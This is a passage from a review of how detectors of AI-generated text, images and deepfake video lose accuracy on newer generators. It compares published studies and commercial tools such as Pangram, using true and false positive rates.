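The losses appear in every row, including the one for a simple detector with no neural network. But their size varies, and at a 5% FPR the result for GPT-5 no longer meets the definition of a collapse. Using the same detectors and texts, a forecaster would count two collapses in 20 transitions at a 1% FPR and possibly only one at 5%.

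The prompt checks also show that detectors can miss AI-written text even without a new model release. With the clarity prompt, detectors trained on the same version they were tested on had a median TPR of 75.9%, and the lowest was 36.6%. Part of the drop from 99.9% comes from the smaller training set, since the original prompt gave 97.3% at the same scale. The rest comes from the instruction, plausibly because a model asked only to improve an abstract keeps more of the human wording.

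The study covers one journal, one language and abstracts from 2009 to 2018. It also leaves out Anthropic's models, which caused Fast-DetectGPT's largest losses among vendors' own releases in EvoBench. Twenty transitions from three vendors show that collapses happen, but are too few to estimate reliably how often.

### Pangram in an outside test and in its own reports

Most institutions buy a detector rather than train one, so Nakajima and Mizuno also submitted 5,000 human-written abstracts, and 400 rewrites from each model version, to Pangram 3.3.2. Pangram wrongly flagged one human abstract, a false positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval 0.0005% to 0.11%). Its miss rate, the share of rewrites it labelled fully human-written, ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Miss rates had no significant correlation with release date (Spearman's ρ = 0.25, p = 0.25).

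The past-only detectors thus failed on GPT-5's text, while Pangram missed it less often than text from any other model tested. These results are compatible because GPT-5 had been available for nine months when Pangram released version 3.3.2 on 18 May 2026, which left the company plenty of time to train on the model's output. Muse-Glimmer came out almost three months after that release.

But new releases can't account for all of Pangram's misses. It missed about 32% of the rewrites on average across all 23 versions, and only five of those came out after 3.3.2. Even if it missed all five as often as it missed Muse-Glimmer, it must have missed an average of about 19% on the 18 older ones.

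Some of the variation may come from how closely each model followed the original abstract. By a measure of similarity in meaning, GPT-5's rewrites were on average the furthest from the originals, and Muse-Glimmer's and Qwen2.5's tied for the closest. If a rewrite keeps more of the human text, a detector has less AI writing to find. Two extreme cases don't establish a pattern, but Muse-Glimmer's 79.8% may not be due entirely to its release date. Detection also varied by field, with Pangram missing 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences, so a TPR measured in one field may not hold in another.

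The company's own paper, *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), reports that the detector flagged 0.02% of 62,971 human-written academic texts, which agrees with the outside test. It also reports that the detector missed 0.00% of 48,443 AI-written texts, a far better result than the outside test found. The paper gives no breakdown by generator and doesn't specify how much of the content came from a person, so a buyer could not have predicted the misses on rewritten abstracts from the 0.00% figure.

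In *Meet Pangram 3.3!*, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its detector had been labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It reported that version 3.3 was a threefold improvement over version 3.2 for GPT-5.5 Pro and more than a fourfold one for Claude Opus 4.7. These multiples are hard to use without the miss rates, because a threefold improvement could mean a fall in misses from 3% to 1% or from 60% to 20%.

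Pangram released version 3.1 of its detector on 16 January 2026 (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*) and version 3.2 on 27 February (Thai, 2026, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*). GPT-5.4 came out a week later, and the update that addressed it arrived on 13 May. The exposure window, which is the time between a generator's release and the deployment of a detector that catches it, was about ten weeks for GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus 4.7, released in mid-April, it was about four weeks.

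In July 2026 the company introduced a new generation, Pangram 4. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives an FPR of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916, and claims better performance than Pangram 3 on material unlike the training data. The three figures cannot all describe the same score on the same test set, because a detector that catches 99.66% of AI text at so low an FPR must have an AUROC of at least 0.9966. Nakajima and Mizuno tested the older generation, so their miss rates are not direct evidence about Pangram 4.

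### Evidence of durable detection

Jabarian and Imas, whose tests of Originality.ai showed how much the threshold matters, got much better results from Pangram in 2025. Its false positive and false negative rates were close to zero across generators and genres, and they stayed low on passages of 50 words or fewer. It was the only detector they tested that could keep its false positive rate to 0.5% or less without seriously lowering its true positive rate.

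Jabarian and Imas's results are good evidence that a maintained detector can catch current models, but they do not show how a detector ages, because the study did not follow one fixed version of Pangram through a series of model releases. The generators included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had all been public for at least three months when the working paper appeared in September 2025, so the company had time to retrain its detector. The results also do not extend to every commercial detector, since Originality.ai missed some text from Claude Opus 4.

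General-purpose language models offer another route to lasting accuracy, since they don't need training on labelled examples from each generator. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single document and asked what share of the prose, and separately of the ideas, came from AI. They counted a share of at least 0.5 as AI. The full test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including the one Jabarian and Imas built.

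Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97.3% of the documents that a model had written from its own ideas, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English documents written by people. Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% and wrongly flagged none. Lowering the threshold made little difference to the best models. When Desai and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of up to 1%, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 96.1% of all AI-written prose, up from 93.0%.

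Many of these datasets were public before the models finished training, so the researchers also tested the models on newer material. On 200 stories from after the models' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On the 1,000 news articles that Pangram 4.1 had labelled, the models' labels matched Pangram's 93% to 98% of the time.

The news test is weaker than its size suggests. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, whose detector classed 812 of the articles as human-written. That leaves fewer than 200 for judging how well the models catch AI text, and nobody knows which generators produced those. The articles were also barely newer than the detectors. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, the date of the earliest article.

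An experiment by Desai and colleagues on identifying the source of AI-written text gives more direct evidence, because they generated the texts and knew where each came from. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and it did so even for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which came out after it. This suggests a company's new model can keep a recognisable style. But Sol came out only one week after Opus 5.5, and Argon three weeks after, so the result covers a short period and may not include a transition as sharp as the one to GPT-5.

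Older frontier models do worse as detectors. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o (August 2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). This could be decay, if the older models fail on text from generators released after them. But accuracy also correlated closely with general capability (r = 0.94), and GPT-4o may never have been good at the task. Separating the two explanations would require testing one fixed model on successive generators.

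### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when detectors are compared at the same point after training. Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors caught a median of 99.9% of rewrites when trained on the version that produced them, which is consistent with Jabarian and Imas's results for Pangram. The collapses occurred when detectors were tested on a version absent from their training data. Jabarian and Imas did not test that case separately, and Desai and colleagues tested it only over short periods.

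The task accounts for much of the remaining difference. In most of the favourable tests, a model wrote the whole text, whereas in Nakajima and Mizuno's it reworded a person's abstract. Desai and colleagues scored this kind of text separately, as human ideas in AI prose. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was 81.3% on these documents and 97.3% on fully AI-written ones. For ProseLens, a trained detector, the figures were 45.7% and 93.9%. EvoBench shows the same contrast for a single version of GPT-4, from June 2023. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.98 on stories and 0.93 on news, but 0.49 on paraphrased social media posts. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, which used the same version of GPT-4, Fast-DetectGPT caught only 0.1% of the rewritten abstracts.

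Desai and colleagues also explain that Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only after the amount of AI editing passes a certain level, whereas their benchmarks count any text that has gone through a language model as AI prose. In one of their datasets, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Because of this difference, they did not score Pangram on human ideas in AI prose, the category closest to the rewritten abstracts. Pangram's 96.7% and its misses of up to 79.8% therefore come from different kinds of text and different versions of the product.

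Text length probably matters less. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection average 751 words, while the prompt for the abstracts asked for no more than 250, and a shorter text gives a detector less evidence. But a detector trained on the right version classified the same short abstracts easily, and Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram stayed accurate on far shorter passages.

Loosening the threshold on Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors to raise the FPR from 0.5% to 5% tripled their TPR on GPT-5, from 19.0% to 57.9%. Pangram's threshold is stricter, at one false flag in 5,000, and a looser one would presumably catch more of the rewritten abstracts. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 both caught about 97% of fully AI-written documents with almost no false flags, so a detector with a strict threshold can still catch most AI text. It misses more when AI-made and human-made texts have similar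 scores, as can happen after a new model release or when a model only rewords what a person wrote.

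## The record for still images

Researchers were testing image detectors in release order by 2023, about two years before the first large tests of this kind for text. Most reported AUROC or accuracy at a default threshold, and few reported TPR at a 1% FPR, so comparing their results with those for text requires some calculation.

### Tests in release order

Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, collected 570,221 images from 14 generators dating from June 2020 to March 2023. They trained a standard CNN on the first generator's images and a fixed set of real ones, then added images from the other generators, one generator at a time, in order of release. After each addition, they tested the detector on all 14 generators. They reported AUROC and the TPR at the default threshold, where the FPR was typically close to zero.

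Once a generator was in the training set, the detector had an AUROC of 1.00 and a TPR of at least 96% on that generator's images. On the next generator, which the detector had not yet seen, the AUROC was at least 0.98 in most cases, but the TPR was much less consistent. For GLIDE, an OpenAI model from December 2021, the detector had an AUROC of 1.00 but caught only 15% of the images.

The apparent collapse on GLIDE was mostly due to the detector's threshold. An AUROC that rounds to 1.00 guarantees a TPR of at least 50% at a 1% FPR, and the actual TPR is usually far higher. The default threshold was stricter than the one that gives a 1% FPR, and the detector's owner could have reset it using only real images.

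Epstein and colleagues concluded that detectors generalize to new generators but perform substantially worse after a major change in architecture. Some of their results fit this well. Adding Latent Diffusion, which generates a compressed version of an image and then decodes it, to the training data greatly improved detection of later models built on it, including Stable Diffusion. The result for DiT fits less well. DiT replaced the U-Net, the network at the core of most earlier diffusion models, with a transformer, yet the detector's AUROC on it was at least 0.98. The last generator, Adobe Firefly, was hard to detect even after training on the other 13, but Adobe had not disclosed its architecture, so outsiders could not check whether a change in architecture was the reason.

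Differences between the image files, such as compression, may also partly explain the high AUROCs. All the real images came from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, while the generated ones came from sources including Reddit, Discord and the researchers' own computers. Epstein and colleagues don't describe compressing both sets the same way.

They also built detectors that mark which pixels of an edited photograph a model has filled in. A detector trained on edits by the first version of Stable Diffusion found 71.7% of the pixels generated by the second version, whose editing model came out a month later. A detector trained on the second version found 96.9%, with almost the same precision. For this task, one update to the same product reduced detections by about a quarter.

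AI-GenBench applies the same idea to a longer period. Its 36 generators run from CycleGAN in March 2017 to FLUX.1 in August 2024, with 5,000 images from each and an equal number of real ones. Pellegrini and colleagues divide the generators into nine windows of four. They test a detector on each new window, then add that window to the training set and continue training from the existing weights. A detector's main score is its average over the eight resulting tests on unseen generators.

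They ran this procedure on three pretrained image networks. The best AUROC was 0.942, for a fine-tuned DINOv2, a large network that learned from images without labels. The best accuracy was 85.3%, for a fine-tuned CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. Because the test sets contain equal numbers of real and generated images, that accuracy corresponds to a separation of 0.71. A much smaller version of CLIP had an AUROC of 0.818 and an accuracy of 73.4%, or a separation of 0.47.

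Scores dipped noticeably twice. The larger dip came when the detectors were first tested on the window containing Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and DeepFloyd IF. The smaller one came two windows earlier, with four generators from late 2021 that included GLIDE and Latent Diffusion. Pellegrini and colleagues report no comparable dip for the final window, which contained Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3 and two versions of FLUX.1, even though its newest models came out 16 months after the newest ones in the training set.

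Stable Diffusion caused the largest dip here, surprisingly, since Epstein and colleagues' detector ranked its images almost perfectly. Both groups had already trained on Latent Diffusion, its direct predecessor. But Latent Diffusion was one of 28 generators in AI-GenBench's training set, most of them GANs, while Epstein and colleagues had only seven, two of which used latent diffusion. AI-GenBench also compresses, blurs and resizes its test images, which removes some of the traces that generators leave. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. If the training mix was responsible, a forecaster can't classify a release as a major change without knowing what the detector was trained on.

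Each window's score is also an average over four generators, so a detector could fail completely on one and its score would still drop only moderately.

### Updates to Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's developer has released successive versions openly, so researchers can look more closely at the effect of single updates. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, tested detectors trained on images from version 1.5, which was released in October 2022. A detector that used the image alone caught 98.4% of that version's output but only 36.7% of the images that Stable Diffusion XL, released nine months later, made from the same prompts. For a hybrid detector, which also used a text description of the image, the rate fell from 96.0% to 81.7%.

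Fine-tuning on newer images reversed the loss, bringing the hybrid detector to at least 96.6% on all three versions in the study. Wu and colleagues found that the original decline correlated strongly with improvements in image quality. With three versions, though, quality is hard to separate from everything else that changed. XL's core network, for example, has 2.6 billion parameters, compared with about 860 million in the earlier versions.

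AI-GenBench also tested its detectors on Stable Diffusion XL, as part of the final window, and their performance did not drop markedly. They had trained on 32 generators, including three earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, while the image-only detector in Wu and colleagues' study had trained on only one generator. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that results from detectors trained on one generator overstate how much performance a well-maintained product would lose, as they can for text.

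Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, studied a later update and controlled the subject matter more carefully. They trained five detectors on human artwork and on images from Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They set aside 10,000 human artworks in ten styles for testing, used software to derive a text prompt from each, and gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They kept the detectors' thresholds fixed.

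The detectors labelled many of the new images as human-made, though they still flagged few human artworks. The best of the five detectors used CLIP. The subjects and styles matched, so a change in content probably does not explain the missed images. Thakur and colleagues emphasise that version 3.5 uses a transformer instead of the U-Net. But it also processes prompts differently, using several text encoders, so the test measures the effect of the whole update, not of the architecture alone.

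### Images posted on X

For their test on X posts, Chrysidis and colleagues used 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they had classed as AI-generated, and an equal number of real photographs that users had flagged for misleading captions. They ran six unmodified detectors on both sets, each with a fixed decision rule. Three were specialised image detectors (RINE, B-Free and SPAI) and three were general-purpose multimodal models (Gemma 3, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini).

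All six detectors' TPR declined. The table shows the four for which Chrysidis and colleagues report figures for both the start and end of the period. The separations use each detector's average FPR over the three years, since its FPR stayed roughly steady.

| Detector | TPR, early 2023 | TPR, late 2025 | Average FPR | Approximate separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.69% | 39.34% | 30.54% | 0.44 → 0.09 |
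| B-Free | 70.66% | 41.73% | 27.81% | 0.43 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 | 82.15% | 62.22% | 31.00% | 0.51 → 0.31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.12% | 45.67% | 21.16% | 0.40 → 0.25 |

By late 2025, a flag from RINE was almost useless for identifying AI-generated images. But even at the start, none of these detectors was close to usable for automatic decisions, because they wrongly flagged between a fifth and a third of the real photographs. GPT-5-mini had the lowest false positive rate of the six. It wrongly flagged 15.06% of real images and caught 55.00% of AI-generated ones.

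Errors in the labels can't explain a fall this large. If RINE had kept its early TPR on genuine AI images and flagged mislabelled real ones at its average rate of 30.54%, about 80% of the "AI-generated" labels in late 2025 would have to be wrong to bring the measured TPR down to 39.34%. In the manual check, 91% of these labels were right.

Leakage may have inflated the early scores of the general-purpose models. It is a less plausible explanation for the results of RINE and B-Free, which had narrower training sets and declined the most.

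The dates of the detectors complicate the forecast more than either problem does. RINE was presented at a conference in 2024 and B-Free at one in 2025, so the images from early 2023 were already old when these detectors came into use. The drop from 74.69% to 39.34% compares one detector's results on old and new images. An owner who deployed RINE in 2024 would have started below the higher figure and seen a smaller drop, so a half-life computed from the whole series would not be the half-life of a detector in service.

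### Published detectors on the generators of 2025 and 2026

The worst results for published detectors come from Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*. Their benchmark contains 126,600 images from 26 generators, 14 of them from 2025 and 12 from 2026, and an equal number of real images on similar subjects. They tested 15 detectors with the weights that developers had released. Accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 55.4%, where guessing gives 50%. These five show how differently the detectors failed:

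| Detector | TPR | FPR | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet (highest accuracy) | 32.6% | 21.9% | 0.11 |
| UnivFD | 50.9% | 45.2% | 0.06 |
| CNND | 9.4% | 3.8% | 0.06 |
| AIDE | 0.1% | 0.7% | −0.01 |
| IAPL (lowest accuracy) | 39.1% | 61.4% | −0.22 |

AIDE flagged almost no images, while IAPL flagged real images more often than generated ones. Changing the threshold would not have made the detectors accurate, because they could barely rank generated images above real ones. CNND, the design that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019 in the "for now" paper, had the highest average precision at 59.2%, compared with about 50% for random scores.

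Much of this could be ordinary ageing. Thirteen of the 15 detectors use implementations from AIGIBench, an earlier benchmark that trained its detectors on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the released weights come from that training set, those 13 detectors were not trained on images from any generator released after August 2022.

But Ding and colleagues had also processed the images in an unusual way. They stripped the metadata from every file and resaved it as a JPEG at quality 100, with reduced colour resolution, so that detectors could not rely on file format, as DIRE had. This could lower the scores of older detectors in two ways. A detector that had always relied on format would lose that clue. Its earlier scores would then have been too high, and the drop would not be due to age. Resaving an image can also erase some of the fine pixel patterns that many detectors use,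 although quality 100 is the mildest JPEG setting.

The treatment of the real images may matter as much. Ding and colleagues cropped and resized them to match the dimensions of the generated ones. Resizing alters the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which several of the tested detectors use to identify generated images. This might help explain why some of them flagged so many real images.

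One could measure how much of the failure is due to processing by testing the same detectors on the files as they were before Ding and colleagues re-encoded them, and on images from 2022 put through the same steps. Without these tests, the results show that the 15 detectors fail on this benchmark, but not how much accuracy each has lost since its release. The results also do not show that modern images are undetectable, since the CNND design reached 84.8% accuracy after retraining on the benchmark's images.

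### A detector with smaller losses

FOX, a detector from Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, gave much better results on many equally recent generators. It adds a small number of trainable parameters to DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Its mean AUROC was 0.961 on 33 generators that were absent from its training data, and 0.934 on the 14 that came out after December 2024. (The 0.974 in the paper's abstract refers to a different set of 14, which includes generators as old as DALL-E 2.)

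The training data make this less of a forecast than it seems. Of the 360,000 generated images in the training set, 98.4% came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and most of the rest came from ICEdit and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. The Gemini images date from 2025. Nineteen of the test generators had come out by the end of 2024, so they were older than nearly all of FOX's training images. The 14 newer ones are a better test, although a few, such as Lumina-Image 2.0 from February 2025, are about as old as the training data.

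Giakoumoglou and colleagues also tested other detectors on the same images, some with their released weights and some after retraining on FOX's training set. Averaging their AUROCs separately for the older and newer generators gives the following:

| Detector | Released weights: 19 older → 14 newer | Retrained: 19 older → 14 newer |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.685 → 0.441 | 0.870 → 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.862 → 0.691 | 0.819 → 0.825 |
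| B-Free | 0.965 → 0.863 | 0.937 → 0.888 |
| De-Fake | 0.861 → 0.839 | – |
| SIDA | 0.877 → 0.917 | – |
| FOX | – | 0.981 → 0.934 |

SPAI did much worse on the newer generators when tested with its released weights. After retraining, it did about as well on them as on the older ones, and the performance of RINE and B-Free dropped much less than before. The test images were the same before and after retraining, so most of the gap must come from the older training data rather than from the newer images being harder for these designs to detect.

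The table also shows that a frozen detector does not always decline. SIDA did better on the newer generators than on the older ones, and De-Fake barely changed. SPAI's performance also stayed flat, but it was mediocre on both groups and so had little room to fall. The retrained version of SPAI had an AUROC of 0.825 on the newer generators, compared with 0.863 for B-Free with its released weights.

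FOX's decline came largely from one generator, FLUX.2 Klein, on which its AUROC was 0.536, hardly better than guessing. Without that generator, its average AUROC on the newer ones would be 0.965. Every detector that Giakoumoglou and colleagues had retrained did about as badly on FLUX.2 Klein. But De-Fake, with its released weights, had an AUROC of 0.865, so the images evidently still contained usable traces.

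At a fixed threshold, FOX missed far more than its AUROCs suggest. With the threshold at 0.5, its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.3 was 99.8% on equal numbers of real and generated images, so its FPR can't have been above about 0.5%. The same real images and threshold apply to the other generators, which makes it possible to work out a TPR from each accuracy figure:

| Generator | AUROC | Accuracy | Implied TPR |
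|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.949 | 72.9% | about 46% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.907 | 76.3% | about 27% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 0.536 | 53.8% | about 8% |

All three TPRs are below one half, the cutoff for a collapse, though they were measured at an FPR somewhat below 1%. Two of the three generators are successors to GPT-Image-1, which was in the training set but made up only 0.75% of the generated images. A looser threshold would catch some of the missed GPT images but also wrongly flag more real ones, and it would do little to catch images from FLUX.2 Klein.

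The FOX and AIGI-26 studies have no published detector in common, which may partly explain why their results on detection in 2026 look opposite. The 15 detectors tested on AIGI-26 did not include B-Free or SIDA, which held up best among those Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran with released weights. Running B-Free and SIDA on AIGI-26 would show whether the choice of detectors or the processing of the images explains more of the difference.

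### When the image ages and the detector does not

An AI-generated image can also become harder to detect as it is shared. Platforms and messaging apps often shrink and recompress uploads, and people crop images or take screenshots of them. Each step can remove traces that a detector relies on. A detector that caught the original can therefore miss a copy, even if no new generator has come out.

Ding and colleagues found that JPEG compression, noise, blur and downscaling lowered the accuracy of nearly all the detectors trained on their benchmark. Their own detector, MAFDNet, scored about 88% on undamaged images. Blurring with a standard deviation of one pixel reduced that to 60%, and a two-pixel blur reduced it nearly to chance. MAFDNet had trained on images from the same generators, so the damage caused the whole loss. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' tests, FOX was more robust to this kind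 of damage than the detectors they compared it with, possibly because DINOv3 had become insensitive to scaling and blur before anyone trained it to detect AI images.

Detectors that judge the content of a picture may depend less on fine traces. In one example from Chrysidis and colleagues, all three specialised detectors missed a clean-looking image of the pope with a rainbow flag, while all three general-purpose models caught it, perhaps because the scene was implausible. Content doesn't help when the scene is believable, and most of the six models failed on a generated image that looked like a worn historical photograph.

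On a platform, new generators and wear from circulation can produce the same decline in a detector's TPR. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 90% of fresh images from a familiar generator and 60% of copies that have circulated. If circulated copies rise from 20% to 60% of the generated images it checks, its TPR falls from 84% to 72% even if no new generator is released. Chrysidis and colleagues' data show when an image was posted, not when it was made, so later posts may include worn copies of older images. The steady FPR doesn't rule this out, because losing the traces left by a generator makes generated images look real but doesn't make real images look generated.

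To separate the two effects, a tester needs images from both old and new generators, each as an original file and as a copy that has been through the platform. The difference in accuracy between old and new originals measures how much the detector has aged, and the difference between originals and copies from the same generator measures the effect of damage to the image. Adding new generators to the training set addresses only the first problem. To address the second, the detector's owner also has to train it on damaged copies.

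## The record for deepfake video and synthetic speech

Deepfake videos differ in how much of the picture is artificial. A face swap puts one person's face on another's, a lip-sync alters only the mouth to match new audio, and an avatar animates a single photograph. Text-to-video generators such as Google's Veo create the whole scene. Many video detectors score individual frames and combine the results, so a new generator can defeat them the same way it defeats an image detector. A detector can also fail on a kind of fake that was missing from its training data, and most tests of video detectors don't separate these two causes of failure.

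### One detector design, two versions of DeepSpeak

*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, reports the most direct test of a video detector on later fakes. The test used two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of webcam videos of people talking and gesturing, along with deepfakes made from those videos. The first version had 220 participants (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2024, *DeepSpeak Dataset v1.0*). Version 2.0 has different participants, and its deepfakes were made with newer software.

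Richings and colleagues' detector has two stages. A neural network first classifies the face in up to 50 frames of each video. A second network then uses the features of those frames, in time order, to classify the whole video. The first stage accounts for most of the detector's accuracy. On a harder task, which also required naming the kind of deepfake, it reached 91.1% accuracy alone and 94.1% with the second stage.

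They trained this design on version 1.1 and again on version 2.0, then tested each detector on both versions:

| Trained on | Tested on | TPR | FPR | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 98.7% | 2.7% | 0.96 | 0.997 |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 64.2% | 4.2% | 0.60 | 0.902 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.3% | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 2.0 | 1.1 | 97.8% | 24.2% | 0.74 | 0.945 |

The older detector missed 1.3% of the fakes in version 1.1 and 35.8% of those in version 2.0, while its AUROC fell by less than 0.10. Resetting the threshold could have solved the problem in Epstein and colleagues' test on GLIDE images, but not here. The detector was already flagging 4.2% of real videos, so an owner who wanted an FPR of 1% would have had to accept a TPR below 64.2%. That TPR may have been below one half, which would make this a collapse, but the published figures are not enough to tell. The newer fakes were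 detectable, since the detector trained on version 2.0 caught 99.2% of them.

In the reverse test, the newer detector caught 97.8% of the older fakes. Richings and colleagues take this as a sign that training on more varied and difficult fakes carries over better. But the detector also flagged 24.2% of the real videos in version 1.1, compared with 0.3% in version 2.0. Its separation fell by 0.25, compared with 0.36 for the older detector, so it did carry over better, but by less than one would infer from the TPRs alone.

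Those false flags also reveal a weakness in the comparison. Changing the deepfake software cannot affect a real video, so the real recordings in the two versions must differ in some way that the detector picks up. The fakes in version 2.0 were made from that version's real recordings, so the same difference may have contributed to the older detector's misses there.

Richings and colleagues also report an accuracy of 69.5% for the older detector on version 2.0, but the rates in the table would give about 82% on the test set they describe, in which 57% of the videos are real. The TPR, FPR and AUROC do not depend on the proportion of real videos.

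### How much time separates the two versions

Richings and colleagues attribute the loss to six months of progress in deepfake generation. Their paper gives release dates of August 2024 for version 1.0 and April 2025 for version 2.0, which are eight months apart. A later release date for version 1.1 might explain the difference.

The age of the software matters more than either figure. More than half of the fakes in the version 1.1 test set came from two lip-sync programs, Wav2Lip from 2020 and VideoReTalking from 2022. The most common lip-sync program in version 2.0, LatentSync, dates from 2024, so for lip-syncs the detector had to handle software two to four years newer. But version 2.0 also contains face swaps made with SimSwap, which dates from 2020.

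Version 2.0 also introduced avatars, which are absent from version 1.1 and make up 51% of the fakes in the version 2.0 test set. If the older detector still caught 98.7% of the face swaps and lip-syncs, its overall rate of 64.2% would mean it caught only about 32% of the avatars. Avatars could therefore account for the entire loss. Richings and colleagues scored the cross-version test only as real or fake, so their results do not show how the misses were divided among the types of fake. In their plot of the older detector's internal features, avatars fell between real videos and face swaps, which is consistent with avatars causing many of the misses.

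A forecaster can use this result as one observed transition between versions, with a loss of about 35 points in TPR, but cannot derive a monthly rate from it. A straight line through the two scores would reach zero within another year, and the test included no third version to show whether the decline continued, stopped or reversed.

### Videos generated from scratch

The step from altered faces to fully generated scenes was larger. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of a single person speaking in public and 2,420 generated ones, each five seconds long and silent. The generated clips came from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The generators worked from a language model's descriptions of the real clips, so the real and generated clips had similar subjects. In some cases the generator also received the first frame of the real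 clip.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors published in 2025 and 2026. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.756 to 0.943 on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, and from 0.440 to 0.697 on DF26. DFD-FCG, which scored highest on Celeb-DF++, scored 0.498 on DF26, no better than guessing.

All nine detectors had trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so their publication dates make them look newer than they are. The age of the training data is probably not the main reason for their failure on DF26. Celeb-DF++ includes fakes made with programs as recent as LivePortrait (2024), and several detectors still did well at ranking its fakes above real videos. The fake scenes in DF26 were entirely generated, so they contained no manipulated faces.

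Within DF26, newer generators were not consistently harder to detect. The best detector, GenD-PE, did worst on clips that Alibaba's Wan 2.2 made from text alone (AUROC 0.586), although Wan 2.2 was the oldest generator in the test. It did best on clips from Alibaba's later Wan 2.6 (0.883). For some generators, other detectors tended to score real clips as more likely to be fake than generated ones. Effort's AUROC for Grok Imagine 1.0, for example, was 0.136.

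A small retraining test helps show whether a detector fails because its training data is old or because the fakes lack detectable traces. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips of official statements from one generator at a time, then tested it on casual videos and studio interviews from all seven generators. Before retraining, its mean AUROC in those two settings was 0.760.

| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Kling 3.0 | Mean over all generators |
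|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.665 | 0.766 | 0.710 | 0.760 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 0.699 | 0.823 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.885 | 0.805 | 0.506 | 0.766 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.655 | 0.723 |

Training on HunyuanVideo made clips from Grok Imagine and Veo easy to rank, though neither generator was in the training data. That supports Shykula and colleagues' view that old training data caused much of the failure. But Kling clips remained difficult whichever generator they used for training, and LTX lowered the mean. A detector's owner who added one new generator to the training set could not have known in advance which others it would help detect.

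The retrained detectors were also surprisingly weak on new clips from the generators they were trained on, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.83 when the generator started from a real first frame. The official-statement setting has only 71 real clips, so each detector had very few examples to learn from. Detectors trained on more clips might do much better, as they did with more data for text and still images, but this test doesn't show that.

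### Detectors compared with human viewers

People are a fallback when detectors fail, and in one recent comparison they did much better than the detectors. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten detectors and 271 viewers on silent five-second clips. The best detector, UCF, had a mean AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.931 for the viewers.

The viewers' figure, though, comes from a panel's averaged ratings. Each person rated 20 clips on a five-point scale from "Definitely computer generated" to "Definitely taken by camera", and Hasan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of the 320 clips, which had about 17 raters each. Averaging removes much of the error that a single viewer would make. Even so, when the ratings were converted into verdicts, the panel caught 70.7% of fakes on average, and 47.5% of those from a group of four advanced methods that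 included Microsoft's VASA-1.

The deepfake methods in this study date from 2021 to 2024, so the results give a rough idea of how a method's age affects detection. Averaged over the ten detectors, AUROC was 0.67 for FaceVid (2021), 0.76 for FADM (2023) and 0.49, no better than guessing, for AniFaceDiff (2024). The viewers' AUROC for AniFaceDiff was 0.994, so its fakes had visible flaws that the detectors did not use. These figures are based on only 20 videos per method, shown in two resolutions.

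Individual viewers did much worse on the fully generated clips in DF26 than on the fakes in Celeb-DF++. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, caught 52.6% of the generated clips in DF26 and wrongly flagged 24.0% of the real ones, a separation of 0.29. On Celeb-DF++, their separation was 0.50. They wrongly flagged real clips at about the same rate in both collections, so nearly all of the difference came from the fakes they missed.

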